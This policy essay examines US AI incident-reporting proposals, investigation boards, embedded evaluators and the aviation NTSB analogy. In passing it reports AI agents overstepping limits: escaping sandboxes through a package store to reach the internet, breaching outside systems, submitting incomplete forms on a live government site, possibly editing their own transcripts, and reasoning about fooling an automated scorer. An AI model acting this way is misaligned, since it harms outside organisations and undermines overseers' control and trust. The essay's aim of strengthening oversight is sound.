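The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies exchange threat intelligence without liability, and a bill drafted in June 2026 would renew it, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. An attacker's address clearly counts as threat intelligence, but an agent's reasoning about how to fool an automated scorer might not, even though other developers could learn more from it. Developers may do better to share such reasoning in the community of interest that NIST plans to set up, where members would exchange lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk.

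### A national-security incident regime

A detailed plan for reporting to government predates the July breach. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a mandatory US system with three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this case.
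2. **Rapid response.** The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If harm could spread, the agency coordinates the containment.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency can investigate the cause, with access to documents, logs and the model, including some access to its internals. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

In Ortega's hypothetical example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them, so the misuse counts as an incident. The developer phones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid operator. Twenty days later, the agency starts an investigation. It finds the method that defeated the safeguards and requires other developers to test their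 models against it.

Ortega's definition of an incident is attractive because staff can compare an event with a developer's written claim, whereas under the OECD's definition of a serious hazard they would have to judge whether the event "could plausibly" lead to grave harm. But a developer could avoid having to report incidents by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Staff would then have to decide whether an event such as a scan of an internal network weakens that claim, which is about as hard as deciding what the scan could plausibly lead to.

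The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the research model behind most of the July breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. If OpenAI had claimed in one that agents in its sandboxes could not reach the internet, its team's observation in late May would have disproved the claim. OpenAI would then have had to notify the agency roughly 45 days before the breach, provided the team knew about the claim.

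### Lessons from power plants and laboratories

Ortega justifies each phase by pointing to industries where an accident could kill thousands of people. US nuclear plants must report faults in safety systems even if no accident follows. In 2024 one plant notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing indicated a coming meltdown. Laboratories that do genetic engineering under federal guidelines must report within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident.

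Whether the same institutions will work depends more on whether people can recognise a reportable event than on whether the stakes are similar, and the laboratory rule seems to transfer best in this respect. An agent that reaches a network it was supposed to be cut off from has escaped its containment, and an engineer can establish this without working out why the agent did it or how much harm might follow.

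The industry's recommendations would leave many such events out of mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses and other early signs to be shared voluntarily, because too many compulsory reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think tank brief, instead recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

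The Forum's point about volume is reasonable, since developers run millions of tests. But a rule limited to escapes from containment would produce far fewer reports than one that covered every strange output. Voluntary sharing is unlikely to be enough. OpenAI had been a party to the Forum's agreement for more than a year when its team saw the message board in May. The public does not know whether OpenAI told the other members, and a voluntary scheme would not have required it to.

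### What the US government has set up since

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The incident involved no break-in, so a reporting scheme limited to breaches would not have covered it.

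NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices published on 16 October, covers such cases because it counts an event as a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. By that definition, the agents' use of OpenAI's package store to reach the internet in May was probably already an incident, not just a near miss. The agencies ask developers to meet any legal duty to report to CISA, and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, The Vanguard USA reports. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

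The TechRadar contributor objects that the practices are written for developers, although about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The objection is only partly fair, because the agencies do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and give them a way to submit reports. But the practices do not give affected organisations a right to see the transcripts.

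Hoefer points out that a candid report would also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for reporting early and frankly. A company could reasonably expect protection for a first report that turns out to be wrong, but protection from liability for the harm itself would leave the people affected to bear the loss.

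Congress has considered firmer duties. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, developers of the most expensive and profitable systems would have to report incidents to DHS within 15 days. DHS could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. As introduced, it would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

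Reporting across borders is even less settled. OpenAI learned of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in August. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, Australia's prime minister said the company gave notice in September by writing to a general government inbox. Named contacts and an emergency line staffed day and night, as nuclear plants have, would be a cheap improvement and are part of Ortega's proposal.

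The United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The reported terms do not specify what counts as an incident or whether the two governments would share evidence. For now, it is safer to treat the channel as a way for them to warn each other than as a source for investigators.

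### The Cyber Safety Review Board and its possible successors

An investigation board could ask every holder of records for evidence, including the affected organisation and the services that an agent passed through. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's 2021 order to create such a board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the NTSB. The board began work in 2022, with members from government and industry.

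The board published three reviews. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft would have been unlikely to publish these findings itself. But the board could not establish how the intruders had obtained the signing key they used, and it had no power to subpoena evidence. Some of its members also worked for technology companies, which might compete with a company under review.

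The board's legal basis was also weak. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established the board by statute, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were reviewing a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies.

Two bills would create a successor whose remit includes AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, proposes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The Senate would confirm its five members, no more than three of them from one party, to five-year terms. The board would employ malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses. Johnson says it would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, so even this board might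 have lacked authority over the July breach.

A Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to review significant cyber incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would need a majority vote under published criteria to open a case, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Placing the board inside CISA could be a problem because developers are supposed to send some of their reports to CISA, so the board might have to investigate whether CISA had ignored a warning.

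Neither board would have enforcement powers or assign liability. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Markey's version may have the better chance of being reintroduced.

### Inquiries and embedded evaluators

Existing authorities can compel evidence. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios.

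An FTC investigation is a poor way to learn why an agent attacked. The agency looks for legal violations, so a company has good reason to send every answer through its lawyers, and the public may learn nothing until a settlement or lawsuit. A congressional committee can question executives in public and publish what it obtains, but it would need specialist help to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Hawley, a Republican, will be in the minority from January. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats have signalled investigations of their own, while Republicans complain that federal agencies are not enforcing existing laws.

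In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Ortega recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. An evaluator already at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board from the team that saw it, and could have asked questions weeks before anyone had to report anything.

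But resident inspectors work for the regulator, and a plant's owner cannot remove them. If a developer picks its evaluators, decides what they may see and can end the arrangement, the evaluators will depend on its goodwill much as METR did. The pledges would be worth more if evaluators could report a serious concern to an agency without the company's permission. Someone would also have to protect the trade secrets the evaluators learn, since they would see far more than an investigator who visits for six days.

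### Does the aviation model fit?

The NTSB is the usual model for these proposals, and parts of it would work well for AI. It investigates accidents but leaves rule-making to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This protects more than a promise not to assign fault, because without such a law a plaintiff could quote even a report that blames nobody. Airlines and manufacturers lend their engineers to an investigation but may not send lawyers to represent them. A similar rule for AI would let developers' researchers explain their models without giving the developers' lawyers control of the evidence.

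AI incidents also lack other conditions that help air crash investigators. People usually notice a plane crash, but most of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. Crash investigators can recover a flight recorder, which airlines must carry in a prescribed format. An AI investigator has to ask the operator for transcripts that the agent may have been able to edit, and no comparable rule specifies what they must contain.

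Aviation also has a common measure of exposure, flight hours. *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo) gives 1,201 US civil aviation accidents for 2024, or about 4.5 per 100,000 flight hours. In 2020 there were fewer accidents, 1,141, but people flew less, so the rate was higher, at about 5.6. The totals alone would make 2020 look safer. Public counts of AI incidents are almost all totals. Dividing them by the number of runs would help, but a run can last two minutes or four days, so developers would probably have to publish the hours their agents spend working and the access they had during that time.

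More than a thousand accidents a year also keep investigators in practice. An AI board would have far fewer cases at first, and its staff might find better-paid work at the companies they investigate. Even the NTSB struggles to fill its seats. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the five-member board would shrink to three unless a new member arrived by early October. A new five-member AI board could face the same problem, and the Senate may disagree sharply about what the board is for.

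Finally, a finding from an aviation accident can still be useful years later. The FAA raised the experience it required of co-pilots in 2013, four years after a Colgan Air crash, but the aircraft and the job had changed little in that time. A finding about an AI model could be out of date in four months, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. An AI board could reduce this problem by publishing early findings about test environments, such as a package store that lets agents reach the internet, because developers are likely to use the same kinds of environment with the next model.
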